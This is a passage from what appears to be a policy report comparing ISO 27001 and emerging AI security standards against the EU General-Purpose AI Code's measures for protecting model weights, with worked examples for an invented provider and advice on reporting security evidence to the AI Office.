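| 4.5(3) | Validate network software (bug bounty) | 8.8, technical vulnerabilities | Conditional |
| 4.5(4) | Validate safeguards against insiders (integrity testing) | 6.1, screening | No counterpart (?) |
| 4.5(5) | Let outsiders report problems (secure channel) | 6.8, event reporting | Conditional |
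| 4.5(6) | Detect malicious activity (EDR or IDS) | 8.16, monitoring | Comparable (?) |
| 4.5(7) | Respond to malicious activity (security team) | 5.24 to 5.26, incidents | Comparable |

| Group | Comparable | Conditional | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored and running weights | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Interfaces | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insider threats | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Assurance | 2 | 4 | 1 |
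| **Total** | **6** | **15** | **4** |

Seven of the 25 classifications are doubtful. Resolving every doubt against ISO 27001 gives 4 comparable objectives, 16 conditional and 5 without a counterpart. Resolving every doubt in its favour gives 7 comparable, 17 conditional and only confidential computing without a counterpart. Either way, most of the objectives depend on choices by the provider that its certificate does not show.

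None of the ten objectives about model weights and their interfaces has a comparable control in Annex A. This is partly inevitable, since Annex A is written for organisations of every kind, but these objectives are the closest to what Article 55(1)(d) protects. Using the totals to say that ISO 27001 covers 24% of the Code would be misleading, because a policy on USB sticks would count the same as a registry of the weights.

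The totals would probably have been worse under the 2013 edition of ISO 27001. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* counts 11 new controls in the 2022 edition. Four rows of the table rely on the new controls for data leakage, monitoring activities and physical monitoring.

The comparison also leaves out subjects that Annex A covers but that have no entry of their own in Appendix 4, including the deletion of old data and the security of suppliers. The invented provider leases its cluster, so the five controls on suppliers and cloud services (5.19 to 5.23) are highly relevant to it. According to the guidance, an organisation remains responsible for protecting information even when a supplier holds it. A provider that worked only from Appendix 4 could overlook what its contract with the cluster's owner needs to include.

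### Differences in precision

Many of the conditional matches are conditional because the Code is more specific. Three of its measures show this best.

| Subject | The Code | Annex A control | ISO guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | At least 256-bit security, keys on a Trusted Platform Module | Define and implement rules for cryptography and its keys | Strength depends on how the company classifies the information; no key length |
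| Copies of the weights | Registry of all devices and locations | Inventory of information and associated assets, with owners | Location "as appropriate"; level of detail to suit the organisation |
| Access checks | At least every six months | Review access rights in line with the company's own policy | Regular reviews and reviews after job changes; no interval |

The 256-bit minimum for encryption is probably the least important of the Code's figures. A 128-bit key already has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try one by one, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77. A company that uses 128-bit encryption would pass an ISO 27001 audit and miss the Code's minimum, but its model weights would be in little more danger. Their security depends more on where the company keeps its encryption keys.

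The registry makes a larger practical difference. An inventory with a single entry, "Model A weights, owner: head of research", can satisfy Annex A, but it would not help the hypothetical provider find the earlier versions on its cluster, which it must do to protect them. The guidance allows for short-lived assets that companies may be unable to record, such as virtual machines lasting only a few minutes. The Code makes no such exception for places that store weights.

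The gap on access checks is easy to fix. If a provider's policy requires a review once a year, the auditors will confirm that it took place, but the Code requires one every six months. The provider only has to change one line of the policy and follow it. Building a complete registry, by contrast, could take months of work across several teams, so a provider planning to close its gaps should not treat all 15 conditional matches as equally difficult.

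Parts of the Code are imprecise. Only the measures on encryption and access checks contain a numerical minimum. Five measures, including confidential computing and red-teaming, apply "as appropriate", and the Code does not define "regular" or "frequent". The Code is therefore closer to ISO 27001 than the three examples suggest, but the two texts use "appropriate" differently. In the Code's glossary, a measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. In the ISO guidance, the right level of detail or protection usually depends on the organisation's needs.

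In the guidance's sample scheme for classifying confidential information, for example, the highest of four levels is for information whose disclosure would seriously damage the organisation's long-term objectives or threaten its survival. The scheme does not include harm to the public. The strength of encryption depends on the classification, so a company that could easily survive the theft of a model might encrypt its weights less strongly. However, the scheme is only an example, and Annex A does require companies to consider the requirements of "interested parties", which can include a regulator.

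The difference in precision also reflects whom each text is for. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs say they drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. It is feasible to prescribe a registry of weights for a dozen similar companies, but ISO 27001 has to leave much more open because hospitals, banks and software firms all use it.

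### Adding the Code's measures to the ISMS

The comparison may be unfair to ISO 27001, because Annex A is not exhaustive. *What is Annex A, and what has changed?*, a guide by the compliance software vendor ISMS.online, says that the Statement of Applicability lists all the controls an organisation needs to treat its risks. A provider could therefore add all 25 measures from Appendix 4 to its ISMS and have the auditors check them.

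A provider could build the Code's security measures into its ISO 27001 management system. It would extend the system's scope to every place where it holds model weights, and record Article 55 and the Code among its legal and other requirements, which it must already track under control 5.31. Its risk assessment would cover the attackers named in its Security Goal and include harm to the public. The provider would then write a control for each measure and add it to the Statement of Applicability. One such control might read: "Every six months, the head of infrastructure reviews all access to the weights and removes any that is no longer needed."

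Once the provider has adopted this rule, the auditors can record a missed review as a nonconformity. An outside body would then have checked that the provider wrote the measures down, assigned people to them and carried them out in the cases the auditors sampled. This is considerably better evidence than the provider's unsupported statement that it has carried out all 25 measures. Staff would also work with one set of controls instead of separate ones for ISO and the Code.

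But such an audit would not establish that the safeguards are strong enough. Auditors can confirm that a sandbox exists and that someone reviews its settings, but they do not test whether it would contain the model. A certifier may also lack people who understand confidential computing or training data. Even if the provider brought all its staff into scope, the starting figure for the length of the first audit would rise by only three and a half auditor days. Unless the certifier added time for complexity, auditors would have to cover the cluster, the stored weights and every measure missing from Annex A in those extra days.

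The certificate would have a broader scope, but it would still state conformity with ISO 27001, not with Appendix 4. The provider could later decide that it no longer needs integrity tests, justify this in its risk assessment and issue a new Statement of Applicability. If the auditors found the reasoning consistent, the provider would keep its certificate despite dropping one of the Code's measures. An official would therefore need to see the Statement of Applicability and the audit reports to check whether the 25 measures were ever part of the ISMS.

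The objection shows that an ISMS is a good place to manage the Code's measures, but not that ISO 27001 requires them. In this example, the requirements come from the Code, and the standard supplies the routine for maintaining the measures. A provider that has done all this should present it as an audited programme for carrying out Appendix 4, not just as a certificate.

The certification audit could count as one part of the external security review in objective 4.5(1). The certifier probably qualifies as "independent external", which the glossary defines as free from financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. However, the objective is to validate the effectiveness of the safeguards, and an audit of a management system mostly examines whether the company follows its own procedures. A provider without enough expertise of its own should therefore add a technical assessment.

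### Replacing a measure under Measure 6.2

Some providers will not be able to carry out all 25 measures as written. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory deviate from any of them, for example because of its digital infrastructure, if it adopts an alternative that achieves the same objective. The signatory must also justify each alternative in its Model Report.

Some objectives leave more room for substitute safeguards than others. Eight aim to reduce a risk, and a provider can argue that a different safeguard reduces it about as much. Seven aim to prevent something, which is stricter. No safeguard prevents every possible theft, so the sensible reading is that a safeguard must stop the attackers described in the Security Goal.

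Suppose the chips in the invented provider's leased cluster don't support trusted execution environments, and the lease runs until early 2028. The provider then needs a substitute for confidential computing. It could instead argue that confidential computing is not "appropriate" on this hardware, so omitting it is not a deviation. This would be risky, because the objective of preventing unauthorised access to weights during use would still apply, and the provider would have nothing in place to meet it.

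A provider that does not use confidential computing should choose a substitute that serves the same purpose, which is to protect the weights from people who control the machine. On a leased cluster, these people include the owner's administrators. Stronger encryption of the stored files would be a poor substitute because it does not protect the weights while they are in use. The cluster owner's ISO 27001 certificate could not replace confidential computing either, because a certificate is only evidence about safeguards.

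A better substitute would combine several safeguards:

- The provider has exclusive use of the machines, so no other customer's software runs on them.
- The owner's technicians cannot log in to a machine while it holds weights.
- Before any maintenance, one person from each company must approve the work, and the provider clears the machine's memory.
- The provider checks at every start that the machine runs only approved software.
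- A record of all administrative activity goes to a system that the owner's staff cannot change.

The provider's Security Goal covers any single employee of the cluster's owner, including one bribed by a criminal group. Under these rules, no employee can get approval for maintenance alone, so the substitute meets the goal in theory. The substitute depends more on people following procedures than confidential computing does. The provider should have a red team test it before relying on it.

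Even if the substitute passes that test, it may not be good enough for long. The provider expects a more capable model in late 2027 and plans to protect it against OC4 operations, which are the routine operations of leading state agencies. Procedures designed to stop one bribed technician are unlikely to achieve the objective against such operations. The provider should therefore record an end date for the substitute, and either replace the chips early or train and run the new model on hardware that supports confidential computing.

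## AI-specific security standards that could supplement or replace ISO 27001

Whether a company meets 15 of the Code's 25 security objectives depends on how strictly it applies ISO 27001, and four other objectives have no counterpart in that standard. Several organisations are writing AI-specific standards that could fill these gaps. To do so, a standard would need to be finished, require protection for model weights wherever they are, specify the attacker to defend against, be precise enough for two assessors to reach the same conclusion, and allow certification by an outside body. As of late 2026, no candidate meets all five conditions. The standard with the most detail on weight theft is a first draft with no certification scheme. The AI standard for which companies already hold certificates has little to do with theft.

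### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, one of the three European standardisation organisations, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice. It sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each principle includes provisions for the companies that develop the system, run it or control its data.

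Only one provision of the standard mentions model weights. It requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where weights or training data could be confidential. The standard does not define "proportionate", so either a password on the storage folder or a rule that two people must approve every copy could be enough. Citing the provision therefore does little to show that protection is "adequate", a term that is also undefined, under Article 55.

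The neighbouring provisions are more useful:

- Developers must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them.
- They must create separate environments for development and tuning, backed by technical controls, in which people have only the access they need.
- If they offer an API, they must limit attacks through it, for example by capping how fast customers can send requests.
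- They must check and clean training data, and record where public data came from. The record should include the web address and the date, so that developers can look up whether a source later reported as poisoned is in their data.

The checks on training data go some way towards an objective in the Code that Annex A of ISO 27001 does not cover.

EN 304 223 lists kinds of attack, such as data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data), but does not specify how capable the attackers are. It lets companies that run AI systems choose their controls partly by cost and "corporate risk tolerance", the same freedom that makes an ISO 27001 certificate hard to interpret.

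TS 104 216, a companion document to EN 304 223, explains how to assess conformity, so an outside firm could check a provider against the standard. EN 304 223 does not set up a certification scheme, and it isn't a harmonised standard for the AI Act. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

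### The draft standard for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC are drafting a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, but it supports Article 15, so it will create no presumption of conformity under Article 55. They released the draft for comment in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry in Germany.

CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more systematic than ETSI's standard. It covers data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs that trick a model into mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Its chapter on testing includes assumptions about what the attacker knows and criteria for passing. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies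 the alternative in its technical documentation.

The attackers are "unauthorized third parties" who try to alter how the system works. The phrase doesn't distinguish a hobbyist from an intelligence service, and it doesn't clearly cover an employee with authorised access.

### Why these standards can miss a training cluster

Suppose three people try to obtain the hypothetical provider's model. A customer sends the API millions of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. An engineer bribed by a criminal group copies the weight files from the leased cluster. A technician carries storage drives out of the building.

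The table compares how the two European texts and the SL5 standard, a draft written for frontier AI companies, deal with each theft.

| Theft | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 | SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer imitates the model through the API | Covered as an attack on confidentiality | Limits on API access | No public API on the protected network |
| Engineer copies the weights | Outside the scope | "Proportionate protections" and limited access | Two people must approve; a hardware cap slows the copy |
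| Technician removes drives | Outside the scope | No provision on buildings | Guarded zones where nobody may be alone |

The draft standard for high-risk systems defines a confidentiality attack broadly enough to include the extraction of model parameters, but a note adds that such attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". A customer who extracts parameters through the model's outputs fits this description. If an engineer instead uses an ordinary login to copy them from a file server, the draft treats this as a matter of conventional cybersecurity, which it leaves to other standards.

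This division makes sense for the products the draft is about. A company that sells recruitment software worries mostly about someone manipulating the software's decisions, and ISO 27001 or a similar standard can cover the servers. An annex to the draft also recommends including AI in the organisation's ISMS. For a frontier model, though, the greatest loss could occur on an ordinary file server. A provider that replaced ISO 27001 with prEN 18282 would therefore have weaker evidence that its cluster is secure, although it would know more about the security of its chatbot.

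Parts of the draft are also difficult to apply during training. The draft calls for the company to determine the system's operating and deployment circumstances, but a model halfway through training has no customers and may not yet belong to any product, so many of these circumstances are still unknown. Under Recital 115, however, providers should protect the model throughout its lifecycle. The draft's measures against poisoning are relevant at this stage, and a provider can apply them voluntarily because the draft can also be used for systems that are not high-risk.

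### Certification under the Cybersecurity Act

The EU's Cybersecurity Act allows the Commission to adopt certification schemes prepared by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first, EUCC, covers hardware and software products such as smart cards and security chips. The attackers a product is expected to resist depend on the product and on the assurance level the manufacturer chooses. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a scheme for AI models.

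A component's certificate can still be useful evidence. For example, a certificate for the Trusted Platform Module that holds the encryption keys would show that a laboratory had tested the chip, but not who at the provider is allowed to use the keys.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which would speed up the development of new certification schemes and extend certification to an organisation's overall "cyber posture". The extension might produce an official EU alternative to ISO 27001, but it would have the same weakness, because a well-run organisation can still protect a particular model badly. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

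The Brussels Times reported in July 2026 that the Commission has a separate plan for an EU capacity to evaluate advanced AI models for cybersecurity. It would support the AI Office and be operational in 2027. The stated purpose is to strengthen outside assessments of AI capabilities and risks, so the evaluators would mainly test what a model can do, such as find software flaws, rather than certify a provider's security. Their results could help providers judge how strong an attacker to prepare for.

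### ISO's AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, is the AI standard most likely to appear beside ISO 27001 on a provider's website. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for it. The standard covers security along with other subjects, such as data quality and the effects of AI on people. It is not designed around a particular attacker and has no specific control for stored weights, so an ISO 42001 certificate adds little to an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence that a provider's model weights are secure.

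ISO/IEC 27090 is more directly relevant because it gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, such as poisoning and the extraction of models through their outputs. CEN and CENELEC used its definition of data poisoning in their own text, which still cited it as a draft in May 2026. Because it is guidance, a company cannot be certified against it. An auditor might use it to ask better questions about an ISMS, much as ISO/IEC 27002 helps to interpret Annex A of ISO 27001.

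### NIST's overlays and its data centre project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several relevant projects. Its Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Such a profile helps managers set priorities, but an assessor could not use it as a checklist of safeguards. Digital Health Insights described it in 2025 as the more strategic counterpart to another project, a set of control overlays.

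The overlays would be more specific. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of its controls contain blanks, such as how often an organisation must carry out a certain test. An overlay fills in some of them and adds instructions for a particular setting. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* plans overlays for five uses of AI, including one for developers, and names model weights among the components to secure. (Until October 2026 the project was called COSAiS. NIST renamed it after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

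The project page offers a concept paper and an annotated outline of one overlay, on predictive AI, so the overlay for developers will probably not be published soon. In the outline, NIST (2026) proposes to assume that the organisation has already implemented the NIST moderate-impact baseline, which contains more than 250 controls and enhancements. A European provider with only an ISO 27001 certificate would first have to compare its controls with that baseline.

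*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), another NIST draft, addresses the data center, which the European standards leave out. It builds on NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and examines the computers, networks and storage used to train and run models. It excludes the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which related work is meant to cover. The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, meant to prepare for later guidelines, and its comment period ended only on 25 September 2026. For the invented provider's cluster, those guidelines might cover the engineer's access to the storage, but the technician with the drives would fall under the rest of the framework.

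### How the SL5 standard protects weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed text on weight theft. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group named after the highest of RAND's security levels, wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53. The standard assumes attackers in RAND's strongest category, OC5, which covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean that they endorse the contents.

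The standard organises protection around "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas for the computers that need direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building. It is part of a larger protected network, where researchers can work with the model's outputs but can't open the weights. Neither the enclave nor the larger network connects to the internet.

Several of the Code's measures have a stricter counterpart here.

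| Subject | The Code | SL5 standard, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction through interfaces | Hardened interfaces, for example with rate limits | Hardware-enforced cap on everything that leaves an enclave |
| Direct access to weights | As few people as possible | Two people authorise operations on weights, one of them with the highest internal clearance |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing, as appropriate | AI chips that can deny the host computer access to their memory, with encrypted links between chips |
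| Software near the weights | Security review of interfaces | Only tested and signed code; no interactive programming |
| Training data | Checks for tampering | Physically separate staging area, automatic screening, human review of suspicious data |

The cap on outgoing data is the most distinctive requirement. Most defences against theft depend on detecting the thief, but a cap also slows an undetected one. It works because model weights are far larger than the text a model produces. Copying the invented provider's one-terabyte model over a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about 93 days. The same connection can carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each, enough to send answers to 1,000 researchers at 30 tokens per second each.

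A thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which reduces the 93 days to about 23. The provider must therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest useful copy.

The measure doesn't transfer easily to a public service. If 100,000 customers read answers at the same time and speed, the service needs about 96 megabits per second, and a thief who could use that whole connection could steal the full terabyte in 23 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest reducing the outputs, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary. Their main use case is a company whose AI does research internally, which needs far less outgoing capacity than a chat product.

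### What the SL5 standard leaves open

Version 0.1 covers only the requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let companies that have prepared switch to it within six months. Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. The draft notes that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks.

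They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether long-distance connections can withstand attacks by a state. If the connections can't, training one model across several sites may be impractical, because companies would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives.

As evidence under Article 55, the standard has some of the same weaknesses as ISO 27001. The company designates which models need SL5 protection, sets its own cap, and decides how often to test whether data can leak out. Its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits each site, so a claim to meet the standard would be a self-declaration. Many of the building requirements come from US intelligence specifications, which could be awkward for a data centre in Europe.

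Work on the standard continues. According to the research programme MATS, the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort in the United States to reach that level, arguing that AI will also make weaker attackers more dangerous.

SL5 would be excessive for the invented provider, whose Security Goal excludes intelligence services that target it specifically. A standard for SL3, the level for criminal groups and insiders, would suit it much better. One may be coming, since the agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop on data centre security lists a talk by a RAND researcher entitled "RAND SL3 Standard". The agenda does not describe the talk.

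### Guidance from the industry

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its July 2024 brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, sets out high-level principles based on members' publications and discussions with their security experts. Most of the principles draw heavily on existing cybersecurity practice, although training and running frontier models pose distinct problems, according to the brief. The Forum's *Publications* lists a newer brief, from June 2026, on security for AI agents.

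Such guidance can help show what is normal among large developers, which is relevant when the law requires only "adequate" protection. It is weak evidence of what they ought to do, because the companies being judged supplied most of the material. An outside body also couldn't meaningfully certify a company against high-level principles.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | What it protects | Attackers assumed | Detail on stored weights | Outside certification | Status in late 2026 |
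|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Types of attack only | One general provision | No scheme of its own; assessment guide exists | In force since December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | High-risk AI systems | Unauthorised third parties | Leaves infrastructure to other standards | Not as a draft | Enquiry ended in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Act schemes | Products such as security chips | Vary with the product and assurance level | None | Yes, for those products | No AI scheme apparent; revision proposed |
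| ISO/IEC 27090 | AI systems | Types of attack | Guidance only | No | Draft in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | None specified | No specific control | Yes | In force since 2023 |
| Cyber AI Profile | An organisation's use of AI and its cyber defences | None specified | High-level priorities | No | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | AI systems and components | Not yet clear | Planned | No | One outline published |
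| NIST data centre analysis | Computing environment | Threats to data centres | Basic recommendations | No | Draft, July 2026 |
| SL5 standard | Weights, methods, inputs and outputs | Top-priority state operations | High | No; the company accredits itself | Version 0.1, March 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Frontier AI | No single attacker level | General principles | No | Published July 2024 |

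None of these texts can currently replace ISO 27001, and several assume that conventional security of the kind an ISMS manages is already in place. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt et al., 2026) likewise aligns with existing standards and is not intended to replace compliance frameworks. The open question is what should be added to ISO 27001 and who should write it.

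### The case for a new harmonised standard

A harmonised standard for Article 55(1)(d) is the only option that would create a presumption of conformity. Providers would know in advance what "adequate" means, and the AI Office could compare them on the same basis. Common technical definitions also have wider support. RAND argued in 2024 that existing frameworks were strong foundations, but that developers and policymakers needed a shared language for discussing the theft of model weights. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, though these would have no legal effect in the EU.

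The main objection is that standards take too long to develop. The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the cybersecurity draft for high-risk systems reached public enquiry three years later. At that pace, a request for Article 55 made now would lead to a draft in late 2029. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the standards bodies skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but it means publishing a text with known criticisms. That could be a mistake for weight security, because a provider that met a flawed first version would already have the presumption of conformity.

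A weaker objection is that attackers could read the requirements in a harmonised standard. Such standards have to be available to the people they affect, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to them. But a standard can require providers to cap the rate of outgoing data without revealing the cap each has chosen, and the SL5 Task Force has published more sensitive requirements than the EU is likely to need.

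### The case for extending ISO 27001

ISO has extended its security standard before, for cloud services (ISO/IEC 27017) and for privacy (ISO/IEC 27701). An AI extension could add a registry of model weights, limits on outgoing data and protection for the weights during use. Certifiers could check these during their existing audits.

Thiergart and colleagues give the clearest reasons for building on an existing framework, although they chose SP 800-53 rather than ISO 27001. They argue that the framework has been tested in practice, that organisations already using it can adopt the additions more easily, and that an overlay shows exactly what is new. The first two reasons apply equally to ISO 27001. CEN and CENELEC's recommendation to include AI in the ISMS also supports this approach, though it does not go as far as proposing an extension.

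Extending ISO 27001 would also be cheaper for providers than adopting a separate standard, because they would not have to build a second management system. But if the extension only added controls to Annex A, each company could still exclude them with a justification. To make certification useful evidence under Article 55, the extension would have to make some controls compulsory for model weights and specify the kind of attacker they must withstand. This would be a substantial change, since much of ISO 27001's popularity comes from letting organisations decide such things for themselves.

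Finding auditors may be harder than writing the controls. The Code's chairs expected at most 15 providers. If each needed 30 auditor days a year, the total would be 450 days, or work for two or three full-time auditors. Few certification bodies would train people in confidential computing for such a small market, and an auditor without that knowledge could do little more than confirm that a document exists. A harmonised standard would face the same shortage if it relied on outside certification. The market would grow if data centre operators and the larger cloud companies also sought the certificate.

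### The case for relying on the Code

The Commission has in effect chosen this course by delaying standards for general-purpose models, as Bertuzzi reported. The Code took less than a year to write, needs no new certification industry, and is already more specific than ISO 27001 about protecting model weights. Providers describe their defences to the AI Office in confidence, so they can include details that would never appear on a certificate.

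Each signatory still sets its own Security Goal, and one with enough in-house expertise does not need an outside body to confirm that its measures work. The AI Office therefore has to do more of the checking itself, and the staff for this are presumably as hard to recruit as auditors.

Relying on the Code seems the best of the three options for the next few years, mainly because the other two don't exist yet. It would work better if it were supported by a detailed technical standard, at roughly SL3, that signatories could cite in their Model Reports and auditors could test against. After some years of use had shown which requirements were worth keeping, that standard could become an extension to ISO 27001 or the basis of a harmonised standard. Starting with a harmonised standard would give the requirements legal effect before anyone knew whether they were good.

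### What the invented provider can use now

The provider doesn't have to adopt any of these standards in full. It can use the provisions in EN 304 223 on checking data and recording its sources for the Code's objective on tampering with training data. It can also apply the cap on outgoing data to its leased cluster. This need not slow training, because training data flows into the cluster.

However, the cap would change how people work. At one megabit per second, sending a new model from the cluster to the API servers would take three months, so the provider would have to move each release on encrypted drives, with two people present. Researchers who now download test versions to their own machines would have to run their experiments on the cluster. The cluster's owner would also have to agree to install the hardware and to let the provider verify that nobody has changed the setting or connected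 a second line.

The provider could add the cap to its ISMS as a custom control, so that its ISO 27001 auditors check each year that it is still in place. It should not describe the result as "SL5-aligned", because a cap addresses only one way of stealing the weights, and a technician could still carry them out on drives.

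## Assembling the security evidence for the AI Office

After a provider has set its Security Goal, compared its controls with Appendix 4 and chosen substitutes for the measures it can't carry out, it still has to present this work to the AI Office. Signatories do so in the Model Report, which they must write before they place a model on the market. Much of the report concerns what the model can do and how the provider prevents harm. One point of Measure 7.3 and part of Measure 7.4 cover security, and they determine where an ISO 27001 certificate fits in.

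### The four items in Measure 7.3

Point (3) of Measure 7.3, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, lists four items. ISO 27001 documents help with some more than others.

| What the signatory describes | What its ISO 27001 documents contribute | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The Security Goal | Nothing, because the certificate names no attackers | The attackers it means to stop |
| (b) All security measures in place | A list of controls within the certificate's scope | How strict each control is, and every safeguard outside the scope |
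| (c) How the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with standards or other guidance | Evidence of alignment with one standard | An argument that these safeguards would stop these attackers |
| (d) Reasons for any substitute | Little, unless the auditors have checked the substitute | Why the substitute achieves the same objective |

The certificate belongs mainly under (c). Signatories report "the extent to which" their measures align with a standard, so they can claim partial alignment, but they have to identify which part aligns. Alignment is only one part of the explanation, because a signatory could follow ISO 27001 everywhere without explaining why a criminal group would fail to copy the weights. RAND's report is more useful for explaining this because it links safeguards to the attackers they are meant to stop.

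The invented provider could write the following under (c):

> An accredited body has certified our ISMS against ISO/IEC 27001:2022 for the API and chat product. The auditors last visited in March 2026 and found two minor nonconformities, which we have corrected. We rely on the certificate as evidence of staff screening, software updates and access reviews for these products. We do not rely on it for the leased cluster, backups or research storage, which it does not cover.

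Two other parts of the Model Report concern security. Under Measure 7.2, the provider justifies why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These could include signs that an intelligence service is targeting the provider, since its Security Goal assumes that none is. Under the last point of Measure 7.3, the provider describes any new security measures it plans for models it will develop over the next six months, including preparing the cluster for stronger attackers.

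### Choosing the methods of assurance

A signatory must also obtain assurance that its safeguards meet the goal. Appendix 4.5 lists seven methods for this, but outside security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties apply only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

The Code calls for regular outside reviews if the provider's internal expertise is inadequate, but it sets no standard for adequate security expertise. It does set one for model evaluators, who may qualify through three years of work in a relevant field. A provider could use this standard for its security reviewers. But experience doesn't make reviewers independent, and engineers who review a cluster they built may overlook their own mistakes. The hypothetical provider has people who can test a website but nobody who has attacked AI hardware, so it needs an outside review of its substitute for confidential computing.

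Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports from outside security reviews in its Model Report. If no outside evaluator tested the model's capabilities, the signatory must justify this. The measure has no matching rule for security, so a signatory could submit a Model Report with no outside security review and not explain why. A provider that relies on its own experts would still do better to explain that choice and describe the experts' qualifications.

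If a provider counts its certification audit as part of the outside security review, this measure requires it to include the audit report, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. That report lists the nonconformities, so the provider can't reasonably count the audit and submit only the certificate.

Red-teaming provides a different kind of evidence, because the testers try to reach the weights instead of checking whether staff follow procedures. Its value depends on how closely the test resembles a real attack. A ten-person group, the size described in the provider's goal, would put in 40 person-months of effort over four months. A red team of four people working for six weeks puts in about five and a half person-months, roughly a seventh as much. If this team fails, that doesn't show that the larger group would fail too. The provider can partly compensate by giving the testers a head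 start, such as an engineer's login or a plan of the network.

Repeated failed attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem. If ten independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level (0.74^10 is about 0.05). Attempts by one team are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. A Model Report should therefore describe what the testers tried, how long they had and where they started, along with the result.

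Bug bounties bring in many more testers, but only for systems that the public can reach. A bounty on the API might uncover a flaw that exposes the weights behind it, but it provides almost no evidence about the leased cluster, which should not be reachable from the internet. A low number of reports may mean that the software is sound or that the rewards are too small to attract skilled testers. How quickly the provider fixed the reported flaws is often more informative.

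### What to disclose, and to whom

The AI Office can't judge protection it knows nothing about, but a complete security file would also be very useful to a thief, particularly if it lists the gaps. Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Model Report, unless national security laws require redactions. The AI Office can specify a secure channel for this.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of the information it receives, including trade secrets. The Commission must also request only the data it strictly needs and protect them with adequate cybersecurity measures. These obligations reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it, so the provider should consider how much detail to include. The Code allows the provider to limit the detail, because it should be proportionate to the systemic risk and the measure calls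 for a description, not passwords or configuration files.

Supporting records can stay with the provider. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps track of its processes and key decisions so that it can show the AI Office, on request, that it follows the Code. It doesn't have to keep these records in one place.

Signatories do not have to publish the unredacted Model Report. They publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. If the hypothetical provider caps the amount of data that can leave its cluster, it could describe the cap at three levels of detail.

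| Document | Reader | What it contains about the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | The provider limits how fast data can leave the systems that store its weights |
| Model Report | AI Office | The limit is one megabit per second, so a full copy takes about 93 days and a compressed one about 23; testers failed to exceed it in October |
| Supporting records | AI Office, on request | Device settings, test logs and the names of people who can change the limit |

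Outside reviewers decide whether to publish their findings, and the measure respects existing confidentiality obligations. A provider's contract with a testing firm could therefore prevent the provider from submitting the firm's report. Before the test, the provider should add a clause that lets it share the full report with the AI Office.

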